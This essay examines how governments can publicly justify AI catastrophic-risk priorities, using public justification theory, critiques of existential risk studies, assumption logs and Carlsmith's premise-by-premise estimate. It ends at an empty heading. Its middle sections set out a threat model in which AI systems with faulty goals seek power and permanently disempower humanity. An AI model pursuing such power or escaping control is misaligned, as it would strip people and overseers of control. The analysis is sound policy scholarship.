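# Justifying to the public the catastrophic-risk reasoning behind AI policy priorities

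## What it means to justify a catastrophic-risk priority to the public

Governments disagree about how much weight to give the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe. Some treat it as a reason for new laws and public institutes, while others regard it as a distraction from harms that people already suffer. Both choices set a policy priority by giving one problem more law, money, staff or attention than others. Both depend on assumptions about what AI systems will be able to do, how likely a disaster is, what prevention would cost and whose interests count. A government owes the public an account of those assumptions whether it ranks the danger high or low.

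Catastrophic risk is the chance of sudden harm on a very large scale, though definitions differ on how large. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) notes that academic definitions of a global catastrophe tend to require a heavy worldwide loss of life, such as a tenth of humanity. Laws and official reports set different thresholds. Existential risk is the subset of catastrophic risk that involves human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, for example under a worldwide tyranny that no later generation could escape. Most definitions count the Black Death as a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because humanity recovered.

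Public justification means giving reasons for the use of state power that each member of the public could accept by their own standards. The idea comes from the social contract theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant, and took its modern form in the later work of the American philosopher John Rawls. It starts from the fact that laws force people to do things. If citizens are equals who reason freely and still disagree about religion, morality and the good life, then telling them "we have the truth and you must obey it" seems a poor way to treat them.

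### The principle and two ways to meet it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Justification* formulates the Public Justification Principle, under which a coercive law is justified for a public if and only if every member has a sufficient reason to endorse it. A reason is sufficient when some considerations support it and none defeat it. Shared good intentions are therefore not enough to justify a law. An anti-poverty programme fails the test if an alternative would plainly reduce poverty more, even if everyone wants less poverty.

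Most theorists apply the principle to the views citizens would hold if they had better information and reasoned better, rather than to their current views. This is called idealisation, and theorists disagree about how far to take it. Paul Billingham's *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* describes a moderate version that corrects obvious errors and adds facts a person could easily find out, but otherwise leaves her values alone. On the account Billingham sets out, for a law to be justified to her, she only has to rank it above having no law on the subject, even if she doesn't think it is the best available.

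Suppose a legislature proposes a law requiring developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk or pay a fine. The fine makes the law coercive. An engineer supports it because she thinks future systems could escape human control. A pastor supports it because scripture commands care for creation. An investor thinks talk of extinction is nonsense but wants to compare companies' liabilities, and a union organiser distrusts the companies.

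On the consensus view, the law must be justified by reasons that everyone can share, or can at least assess by shared standards, so these four private motives are not enough. One such reason might be that people exposed to a serious danger should be able to find out what its makers are doing about it. On the convergence view, the four motives are enough to justify the law to these four citizens, just as two traders can both gain from swapping apples for bananas without caring why the other wants the fruit. Most philosophers in this tradition hold some form of the consensus view.

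The two camps apply different tests to a reason. Convergence theorists require only intelligibility, which means the engineer must be able to see that the pastor's reason makes sense by the pastor's own standards. Accessibility is a stricter test, which the engineer's estimate of the danger passes if a colleague who rejects her figure can still check it by scientific standards that both accept. Under shareability, the strictest test, a reason must count as a reason for everybody.

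Convergence looks attractive for AI policy because a law could pass without agreement on how likely a catastrophe is. That advantage shrinks as the law becomes more restrictive. An investor who welcomes a disclosure rule has no similar reason to welcome a licensing system or a ban on training large models. Without his support, the case for the law depends on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be. The philosopher Jonathan Quong also objects that convergence lets people offer others reasons they do not themselves believe are good. A minister could present the same law as investor protection to one audience and as the defence of humanity to another.

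### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Lawmakers can base road safety laws on evidence from a century of crashes. Porter and Gibbons (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that nobody can wait for an existential catastrophe and then study which policies would have prevented it. Smaller AI failures do happen and provide evidence, but predicting a worldwide failure from contained ones still requires an inference that citizens can reasonably dispute.

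Numerical estimates are not enough to justify a catastrophic-risk priority to the public. Cremer and Kemp collected three from well-known writers. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put it above one in four, and the astronomer Martin Rees gave even odds of collapse or extinction by 2100. These figures combine all causes, and Rees's covers a broader event than the other two. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments must be able to explain any such estimate before using it to restrict people.

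Idealisation is especially difficult when experts disagree. Billingham gives the example of a law that makes car owners pay for new equipment to cut emissions. Becky thinks everyone has sufficient reason to accept the law, since any reasonably informed person would accept the science behind the equipment. Colin replies that the science is disputed, so some reasonably informed people would not accept it. They share a theory of public justification and a view of what it requires, and differ only over how much knowledge to credit to their fellow citizens. That difference alone determines whether the law is legitimate. A law requiring safety tests for AI models would raise the same dispute, over evidence that is less settled than the evidence about exhaust gas.

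The moral premises are contested too. Bostrom has argued that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives, because so many people might live in the future. That conclusion depends on something like longtermism, the view that effects on the far future deserve very great weight in present decisions. Yet theorists of public justification usually exclude future generations from "the public" and draw its boundary at the nation-state. The interests of future people and people abroad then count only insofar as living citizens have their own reasons to care about them. These limits are awkward for a harm that could affect every country and prevent later generations from existing, but there is no agreed alternative.

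### Cremer and Kemp's critique

Existential risk studies, a small academic field, grew out of Bostrom's work in the early 2000s, and its ideas have reached the United Nations and the British government. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Oxford and Cambridge centres for the subject, argued that the field's founders had built a narrow set of values into what looked like risk analysis. They called this the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs: transhumanism, the view that exploring posthuman ways of living is valuable; total utilitarianism, the view that actions should be judged by the total well-being they produce, so that extra happy lives add value no matter whose they are; and a strong form of longtermism.

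Cremer and Kemp's best evidence comes from the definitions of existential catastrophe. Bostrom's covers the permanent destruction of intelligent life's "potential for desirable future development", and his list of ways this could happen includes never reaching technological maturity, roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, humans could live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress and still count as victims of an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would put that future in the same class as a nuclear war that kills everyone. The definition matters for AI policy because, if failing to build powerful technology is itself an existential catastrophe, a permanent halt to AI looks unacceptable before anyone has assessed the harm it would do.

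Ord's definition uses the more neutral phrase "long-term potential" and leaves its content open. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential that has not yet been defined. They also note that Ord ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years, but favours research into building advanced AI safely over delaying or stopping it. They suspect he assumes, without saying so, that the technology will arrive whatever governments do. As a counterexample, they cite a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that area. One treaty does not show that states could halt AI, which has far greater commercial value, but it does show that "this cannot be stopped" is a political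 forecast that needs its own defence.

*Democratising Risk* argues that researchers should study the probability of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different possible futures. They should also state their moral and empirical assumptions, learn from disaster and climate research, and bring in people with different values. Above all, proposals should go to deliberative assemblies and then to a wider group of citizens for approval, since those citizens will bear the risk. When Cremer and Kemp (2024) reissued the paper as a book chapter, they kept these demands and put "response risk", the danger that a measure against catastrophe does serious harm itself, near the front. Their historical cases include the Patriot Act, which the United States adopted 45 days after the attacks of September 2001.

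Cremer and Kemp offer thin evidence for their claim that the approach is unrepresentative. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism) and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men. Neither survey measured what the wider public thinks about catastrophe. They accept that more such research is needed and that an unpopular view may still be correct.

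Critics have also replied that the field's main conclusion does not depend on the disputed values. A person might have no interest in posthumans or space colonies, hope only that eight billion ordinary people will go on living on Earth for another 100,000 years, and give each future person one hundredth of the weight of a living one. If people live about 80 years, that future holds some ten trillion lives. Even at one hundredth of the weight, they count for as much as 100 billion people alive today, about twelve times the present population. This person has ample reason to want to prevent extinction. Someone who cares only about people alive now also has a reason, because extinction within those people's lifetimes would kill them.

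This convergence argument works for extinction, but it doesn't support the wider definition, since neither of these people has any reason to regard a technological plateau as a catastrophe. The reply therefore doesn't undermine Cremer and Kemp's most useful proposal, which is that officials should say whether a policy is meant to prevent mass death, extinction or the loss of some particular future, because these goals have different supporters.

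Another complaint was that Cremer and Kemp were unfair to Bostrom. They treat his "vulnerable world hypothesis" as an example of where such thinking leads, because Bostrom considers constant surveillance of everyone as protection against technologies that could destroy civilisation. His defenders answered that he never claimed to know the hypothesis was true, and that he discussed the dangers of surveillance at length. Cremer and Kemp had pointed out that the article appeared in a policy journal with a box of policy implications. Both observations are accurate. People who pass a conditional argument on to ministers can easily leave out the condition.

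Critics also found the call to "democratise" vague, since hardly anyone in the field objects to involving more disciplines or wants citizen juries to do the research. The paper is clearer than that, because it gives citizens the job of judging recommendations. It offers much less on how an assembly of living people should represent those not yet born.

Some of these demands later won support inside the field. In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge centres held a workshop, and 18 of those who attended signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023). They argued that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to favour a single method, so the field should use several, and that no one could be certain which ethical theory is right. They wanted the power to support research spread across the community instead of held by a few funders.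 They also hoped for "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people back the same action without settling their deeper differences. The signatories acknowledged that their approach would take time and money, cause more conflict, and slow agreement on what to prioritise.

On an online forum, commenters objected that the statement praised diversity without specifying which kinds. One noted that many viewpoints are rare in the field, including some the signatories would not want to welcome. Gideon Futerman, the lead author, answered that the vagueness was deliberate, that he did want some views kept out, and that the community would have to negotiate its own boundaries. That answer may be enough for a research community, but a government that consults the public has to decide whom to invite and defend its choices, so officials still have to answer the commenters' question.

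### If every reasonable person holds a veto

The Public Justification Principle requires that each member of the public have sufficient reason to accept a law. A single reasonable citizen who, all things considered, prefers no law to the proposed one can therefore block it, and a country of millions will nearly always have such a citizen. Philosophers call this the empty set objection because the set of justified laws may turn out to be empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry ranks it as the most powerful objection to the principle. Critics direct it mostly at the convergence view, which allows the widest range of reasons for rejecting a law.

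Gerald Gaus, the leading convergence theorist, replied that people will accept many rules they consider second-best, because having no rule would be worse. This is persuasive for property or contract, where everyone needs some rule. It is weaker for precautions, because a citizen who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy believes he loses nothing if the disclosure law fails.

The sceptic's veto has this force only because the theory usually presumes in favour of liberty. As the philosopher Stanley Benn put it, "the burden of justification falls on the interferer". But it is not obvious who is interfering. A company that trains a system that might cause mass deaths exposes people to a danger they never agreed to. The state is also involved, since it enforces the company's contracts and protects its trade secrets. Some theorists count such background structures as coercive. If they are right,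 the absence of a law also needs justifying, and a worried citizen can reject it for the same kind of reason that the sceptic rejects the law.

Two opposed vetoes settle nothing, and the worried citizen's veto needs limits because otherwise anyone able to imagine a disaster could block any activity. Cremer and Kemp suggest a threshold of plausibility to separate speculation from risks that deserve serious attention. That threshold would have to apply to confident assurances of safety as well as to predictions of disaster.

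One way out is to justify the procedure by which a legislature decides, rather than each law. Rawls applied his principle to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. On that approach, if citizens have sufficient reason to accept the procedure, the legislature can adopt a precaution despite a minority's objections. Another way is to discount objections that rest on plain mistakes. This helps a little, but Becky and Colin have already shown its limit, and critics such as Nicholas Wolterstorff find it patronising to coerce people on the grounds that better-informed versions of themselves would agree.

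A citizen may still insist that a law is not publicly justified when the government says it is. The philosopher Steven Wall argued that this creates a dilemma for the convergence view. If the government must give way to every such citizen, it can keep hardly any laws. If it need not, it forces its own view of legitimacy on people who reasonably reject it. Billingham defends the second option, arguing that respect for people's values does not have to extend to their beliefs about legitimacy itself. This seems right, since the alternative is close to anarchy, but it means that officials will sometimes overrule a citizen on whether she has been given good enough reasons, so other people should be able to check that judgement too.

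A government can therefore realistically offer only something weaker than the principle. It can make a priority contestable, meaning that people can challenge it, the decision-maker must answer, and the challenge can change the decision. Some reasonable people will still be unconvinced, so officials should not describe a contestable policy as something everyone has reason to accept.

### Existential risk as an argument against democracy

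Cremer and Kemp assume that more democracy leads to better decisions about catastrophe. J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons start from the same danger but come to doubt democracy itself. They use Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which imagined parties choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be or which generation they will belong to. The parties must choose principles that they would want every earlier generation to have followed. Nobody would want those principles to have left humanity exposed to extinction, so the parties care a great deal about existential risk.

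The parties also know some general facts about voters. Learning about politics takes effort and almost never changes a result, so most voters stay ignorant, and many think carelessly for similar reasons. Politicians who want re-election favour benefits that arrive soon. Porter and Gibbons, who define democracy as any system with equal and universal suffrage, doubt that it always minimises existential risk. They conclude that the parties therefore have reason to reject democracy as a requirement of justice. They propose "political experimentalism" instead, which would permit trials of some non-democratic systems that still protect the other basic liberties. Their candidates include systems that give more power to knowledgeable people and government by people chosen by lot.

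They call the reason significant but not necessarily decisive, because they leave aside Rawls's main argument for equal political liberty, which appeals to citizens' self-respect. They also do not claim that another system would do better.

Even in this limited form, the argument has weak points, the first of which is its evidence. Porter and Gibbons compare the parties to a man betting on horse races who sees one colt limping past in casts and knows little about the other horses. But some alternatives to democracy have been tried. Existing democracies are richer than existing non-democracies and less prone to famine, and Cremer and Kemp add that democracies go to war less often. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voting explains this record, and reply that some untried system might do even better. It might, but this possibility gives little guidance because untried systems could also be worse.

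The reasoning also applies more widely than Porter and Gibbons need. It is doubtful whether free speech always minimises existential risk, since someone could publish instructions for making a pathogen. If doubt of that kind gives the parties a reason to drop a requirement of justice, it would also give them a reason to drop most liberties. Porter and Gibbons say their argument neither requires nor rules out further revisions to Rawls's principles, but this does not resolve the difficulty.

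An experiment meant to lower one existential risk could also raise another. Porter and Gibbons count permanent, inescapable oppression as an existential catastrophe, and taking the vote away from part of the population removes one of the main peaceful means of reversing a political mistake. They would answer that their systems must keep every other basic liberty and must benefit those with less political power. But those guarantees might not hold once the people they protect could no longer vote out the government. Selection by lot is the least troubling of their candidates, and it is close to the citizens' assemblies that Cremer and Kemp recommend.

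The paper gives little help to a government that wants to bypass its legislature in the name of AI safety. Rawls allows the parties to rely only on general facts that are well established and uncontroversial. Porter and Gibbons base their argument on asteroids, nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and they list misaligned AI among the risks whose status is still debated.

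## Writing the reasoning down as premises

Citizens can challenge a priority only if they can see the reasoning behind it, and the reasoning about AI catastrophe is often missing. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that warnings about human extinction are mostly vague and seldom trace, step by step, how today's systems could come to threaten humanity. Assurances that there is nothing to worry about tend to be brief too. Officials on either side can do better by using a technique from elementary logic, writing the priority as a conclusion and listing the premises it needs.

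### How to list the premises

The conclusion should name an action and what it takes precedence over. "AI is dangerous" does neither. For the publication law, a usable conclusion would be that the legislature should require developers of the most capable AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and should take up this bill before its other AI bills. The ranking is easy to forget, but it matters because someone who likes the law may still think a bill against AI-enabled fraud should come first.

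The drafters can find the premises by imagining a legislator who accepts everything on the list so far and still votes no. For example, she might agree that dangerous models are coming but expect companies to publish bland documents and carry on as before. Her objection reveals an unwritten premise, that publication changes what companies do. The drafters add it to the list and repeat the exercise until they can think of no other reasonable grounds for voting no.

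Each premise should make only one claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) explains that, in reasoning about catastrophic risk, an initial failure, its spread, the collapse of safeguards and the loss of any chance to recover each need their own argument, and evidence for one does not establish the others. For instance, a model's high exam scores are not evidence that people would be unable to switch it off.

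The drafters then sort the list, because different kinds of premise call for different evidence:

- Factual premises describe how things are now, such as what developers already disclose. Records and measurements can settle them.
- Causal premises link an action or event to its effects. Experiments and comparisons with similar cases bear on them.
- Forecast premises predict what will happen, such as what AI models will be able to do in five years.
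- Moral premises say what matters and how much. More data will not settle them, and experts have no special authority over them.
- Feasibility premises concern whether the government can carry the policy out. Civil servants and the regulated companies often know most about these.

Many ordinary sentences mix the types. For example, the claim that AI threatens humanity's potential is both a forecast and a moral judgement, and a listener who doubts only one of them cannot say so until the drafters split the sentence.

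The last step is to find the premises the recommendation most depends on. The drafters suppose each premise in turn is false, keep the rest, and ask whether they would still recommend the policy. If publication does not change what companies do, little of the case for the law remains. If AI systems will never escape human control, the law may still be justified, because criminals could use a powerful model to cause mass deaths. The drafters should also test premises in pairs. Loss of control and criminal misuse might each justify the law without the other, so neither looks essential when tested alone, but the law would be hard to defend if both fears were baseless.

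### Tools that governments already use

Britain adopted a formal version of this procedure after an expensive mistake. In 2012 the Department for Transport cancelled the award of a major rail franchise because its analysis contained errors, and the Treasury then reviewed the models that departments rely on. In 2015 the Treasury published the *Aqua Book*, its guide to sound government analysis. Analysts who follow it keep an assumptions log, which lists each assumption with its source, their confidence in it and what would change it. They also agree the main assumptions with the official who commissioned the work, so that she cannot later dismiss them as a technical matter outside her responsibility.

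The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army as the Cold War ended. Planners identify the assumptions in an existing plan and mark those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, meaning that the plan depends on them and some plausible event could make them false within the plan's lifetime. For each, they list warning signs of failure, "shaping" actions that help keep the assumption true, and "hedging" actions that prepare for its failure. A government could apply this to the publication law by paying independent experts to read the companies' plans, which is a shaping action, and by drafting a stricter law in advance in case the plans turn out to be empty, which is a hedging action.

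American intelligence analysts use a shorter exercise called the key assumptions check. They write down their current judgement, list every stated and unstated premise behind it, ask why each must be true, and keep only those the judgement needs. A CIA primer from 2009 illustrates the method with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Investigators and commentators widely assumed that the sniper was a lone white man in a white van, but the killers were two black men in a blue car. People had little evidence for the van or the lone gunman, but had repeated these guesses until they took them for facts.

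*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts who wanted a similar system, one that tracks every assumption in a risk model along with its evidence and confidence level. Such models depend on guesses about how often people attempt attacks, how much expertise each step takes and how well defences work. Modellers usually make these guesses when they build the model, and the guesses can go out of date without anyone noticing.

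An entry in the log for the publication law might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Developers that must publish their safety plans will manage catastrophic risk better. |
| Type | Causal |
| Source | Analogy with the US Toxics Release Inventory, which has made factories report their chemical releases under a 1986 law. Reported releases fell, though researchers dispute how much of the fall disclosure caused. |
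| Confidence | Low to moderate. Anyone can compare tonnes of a chemical from year to year, but safety plans are much harder to compare. |
| If false | The law loses its main benefit, so this assumption is load-bearing. |
| What would change it | A comparison of developers' safety testing before and after the law, or signs that companies publish plans and then ignore them. |
| Owner | A named official, with the date of the last check. |

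A log kept honestly will contain entries like this one, where the argument depends on an assumption with little evidence behind it. An inexpensive measure can still be worth trying on weak evidence. Recording the weakness lets critics see which assumption to challenge, and it gives legislators a reason to require the data that would show whether the law works.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to set out a case for AI catastrophe as premises is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety. It considers one danger, that people will build highly capable AI systems, lose control of them and end up permanently without power. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion; that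 make and carry out plans; and that understand what gaining or losing power would mean for those plans. The worry is that such a system would seek power if its objectives were faulty, because power helps with almost any objective.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gives his estimate of the chance that all the premises come true by 2070.

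| Premise | Probability | Running product | Final total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek unintended power than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
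| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe: losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and would have added a percentage point or two for similar scenarios in which one of the premises is false. The reasons behind the figures are as useful as the figures. The 40% for disempowerment, for example, reflects Carlsmith's view that the world might well get the problem under control after a trillion dollars of damage (roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina) but before humans lost all power.

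Because the probabilities are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total. Raising alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% gives about 10%. Cutting disempowerment from 40% to 5% gives about 0.6%. AI has advanced a long way since 2021, so anyone repeating the exercise today would need a new figure for timelines, but even certainty on that premise would raise the total only to about 8%. A much higher total would also require more pessimism about what happens after such systems exist. Faster progress could also justify that pessimism, because it would leave less time to learn how to control them.

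Unlike the other premises, the catastrophe premise is largely a moral judgement about whether a future in which AI systems hold power would be much worse than one in which humans do. Carlsmith gave it a probability of 95% and admitted to not having thought about it very much. Carlsmith also left open what people should do about the danger, calling this "a further question". A government that adopts the 5% estimate still needs causal, moral and feasibility premises to justify any particular law.

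In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the estimated chance of catastrophe to above 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises, so readers cannot tell which belief had changed. That omission weakens the exercise, because the argument was split into premises to let people disagree with particular ones. The original report also included a caveat that is easily lost when others quote it: optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% from day to day.

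### What the reviewers objected to

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen or so people to review the argument, and the premise list showed where they disagreed with it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, kept Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures but thought the other three premises less likely, and arrived at 0.5%. Nate Soares (2021), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI catastrophe, arrived at about 77% in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave its three premises 85%, 95% and 95%.

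Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a long chain of premises can push an estimate down. People are reluctant to write very high numbers, and the effect compounds. Six premises that each deserve 95% give 74%, but a cautious person who writes 80% for each gets 26%. People also find it hard to imagine fully that the earlier premises have come true. In a world that has already released power-seeking systems and suffered a trillion dollars of damage, human caution has failed badly, which should raise one's estimates for the later premises. Finally, the conclusion can be true even when a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepted this last point and therefore called the estimate a lower bound.

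On an online forum, a commenter on Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) made the same complaint by pointing out that a 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed like a lot of confidence on such an uncertain question. Carlsmith replied that not breaking a claim into premises is also risky, because it hides how many separate things must go wrong. Another commenter noted that good forecasters often break questions up to make those separate things visible, since people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

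Carlsmith checked the original estimate by estimating the three-premise version separately. At 65%, 35% and 20%, it comes to a little under 5%, close to the original, though Carlsmith conceded that someone who had spent months with the longer list was unlikely to produce an independent answer. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, provided a better test by putting the argument to superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that their median probability for the whole argument was 1% when they were asked for it directly. Multiplying their medians for the six premises gives only 0.2%. Part of that gap is arithmetic, because the product of the medians need not match the median of the forecasters' overall probabilities. Still, a fivefold difference between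 two ways of asking the same group is a good reason to ask both ways and publish both answers.

The separate answers were more informative than the total. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the early premises (80% for timelines, 90% for incentives and 58% for alignment difficulty) and much lower ones to the later premises (25% for high-impact failures, 5% for disempowerment and 40% for catastrophe). They mainly expected people to contain the damage, but a minister who heard only "1% against 5%" might conclude that they doubted AI would become powerful or hard to control. Carlsmith moved somewhat towards their view but found few of their written arguments persuasive. He also saw little reason to defer to forecasters on the catastrophe premise, which is mostly philosophical.

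Some critics doubt that multiplying probabilities suits the subject. Jackson and colleagues warn that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent when they are not. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the chances of the two rise together. Carlsmith's method can in principle handle this, because each probability is estimated as if the earlier premises were true, but it relies on people actually making that adjustment. Sienicki and Sienicki object more broadly that a single formula hides the differences between routes to disaster, such as an AI system pursuing faulty goals, a person misusing a system that works as intended, or companies cutting corners in a race. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the first of these, so an official who quotes it as "the risk from AI" implicitly treats the risk from the others as zero.

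A premise can also combine too many claims. *Alignment difficulty* depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any objective. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) rearranges Carlsmith's argument so that "some systems will develop misaligned goals" and "some misaligned systems will seek power" are separate claims, each of which can be tested against its own evidence. This is an improvement because some of the most serious criticism is aimed at the second claim. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the original reviewers, put the overall risk at 0.00002%, with 0.1% for alignment difficulty. His paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence supports a version strong enough for the argument to work. If Thorstad is right, the case for concern about power-seeking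 AI needs a different basis, but the case for concern about misuse is unaffected.

### Finding the premises people actually disagree about

Carlsmith's critics were responding to a list of premises, but most public argument about AI has no such list. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) extracted premises from conversations on 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of interviews with technologists, scientists and others, to see where the two sides diverge.

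In the first stage, two AI language models separately read an AI-written summary of each guest's views on AI and list the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including those the guest left unsaid. They tag each premise as factual, forecast, causal, evaluative or definitional. A third model compares the two versions and decides on the final one. In the second stage, the researchers pair optimists with pessimists on the same topic, and the models look for premises that cannot both be true. The models also separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved.

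The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, so a moral debate between them would not address their disagreement. LeCun is an optimist, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible. They disagree about whether capabilities will arrive slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

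The same pattern held across the study's 7,477 pairs of conflicting arguments about existential risk. Causal claims made up 29% of the premises in those arguments but 40% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of premises but 26% of root disagreements. Factual claims made up 39% of premises but only 19% of root disagreements. Evaluative premises, which correspond to moral ones here, made up 11% of root disagreements, also less than their share of premises. Forecasts made up an even larger share of root disagreements about AI and jobs. Disagreements about AI companions seemed to come more from values and definitions, such as what counts as a real human connection, but the sample was too small to be sure.

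Perhaps the most useful result for officials is that people often leave out premises, especially evaluative ones. In 76% of cases, the argument for a conclusion had at least one unstated premise. Speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, compared with about 9% of their factual ones. A government that asks experts to write down their reasons should therefore expect many of the moral premises to be missing, and ask for them specifically.

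Several limits affect how far a government could rely on the study. The guests on one podcast are a poor sample of the public, and Koçak and colleagues analyse the reasons people give, which may differ from their actual reasons for believing something. The human checks covered only the first stage, so they don't show whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. Two doctoral students reviewed the premises that the models had extracted from 30 summaries, and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. An earlier version, produced before the researchers improved their instructions to the models, had raised some doubts about 11 of 109 chains.

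There is also reason to think values matter more than the figures suggest. The researchers respond that their method recovers unstated values, and that a separate project, which kept opposing experts in discussion for months, also traced their disagreement to forecasts and causes. But two people who agree that extinction would be terrible may still disagree about how much to pay for a small reduction in its probability, or how much weight to give people not yet born. These differences are unlikely to come up when an interviewer asks whether AI will destroy humanity, though a legislature has to confront them when it passes a budget.

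### Two priorities side by side

A government that prefers speed and light regulation also relies on premises, though it may see no need to list them because doing little about a danger looks like having no policy. These premises come from two lines of argument.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades. A new method must first become a useful product, and then businesses, hospitals and public bodies must reorganise around it, which they do slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They expect people to keep control of AI through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They think governments should build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm, and they warn that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence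 could concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

The second argument is about competition with China. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, the US government argued that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the greatest economic and military advantages. If so, rules that slow American companies would give those advantages to a rival.

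| | Publication law | Speed and light regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Developers of the most capable models should have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, and this bill should come before other AI bills. | The government should speed up AI development and add no new duties aimed at catastrophic risk. |
| Factual | Developers know things about their models' dangers that the public does not. | Chinese developers are close behind, and existing laws already cover most harms. |
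| Forecast | Within several years, some models could help to cause a catastrophe. | AI will change society over decades, which leaves time to correct mistakes. |
| Causal | Developers that must publish their plans will manage the danger better. | New safety duties would slow American developers enough to cost them the lead. |
| Moral | People exposed to a serious danger should know what its makers are doing about it, even at some cost. | Losing the lead would be worse than accepting a small chance of catastrophe. |
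| Feasibility | Officials can tell a serious plan from an empty one without exposing information that helps attackers. | If a serious danger appears later, the government will notice and act in time. |

If we suppose each premise false in turn, we find a problem in the right-hand column. If AI changes society over decades, a lead of a few months in building the best model should matter little, because the country that uses AI most effectively will win. If a short lead is decisive, then AI is moving fast enough to transform economies and armies within a few years, and the government has less reason to assume it can wait for danger to appear. Supporters of speed might repair the argument by saying that armies will adopt AI much faster than hospitals do, or that a small lead grows over time. But each repair is a new premise that needs its own evidence, and military adoption at that pace would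 strengthen some of the other side's fears.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept the right-hand conclusion as it stands. They support measures that help governments learn about AI's risks, including transparency requirements and whistleblower protection, and they doubt that a lead in building models decides much. A person can therefore agree with their whole essay about slow change and still favour the publication law as a low-burden way to find out whether the essay is right. That person might reject the claim that the bill should come before other AI bills, because that claim depends more on how likely a catastrophe is.

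The strength of the causal premise about losing the lead to China also depends on which law it is used against. The premise is weak against a disclosure duty like the one California has enacted, because writing and publishing a safety plan costs a company very little compared with training a leading model. It is much stronger against a licensing system that could delay a new model for months, so a minister who opposes both laws needs another reason to reject the disclosure duty.

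## Stating how likely a catastrophe is

The premise that some AI models "could help to cause a catastrophe" within several years is too vague for a legislator to know how worried to be. One reader may take "could" to mean one chance in three and another one chance in a million. Many people who write about the danger therefore give a probability, often nicknamed p(doom), such as Carlsmith's 5%. Researchers disagree about whether governments should use such figures. That disagreement matters as much to officials who think the danger is small as to those who think it is large, because both groups are relying on an estimate.

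### The case against using the numbers

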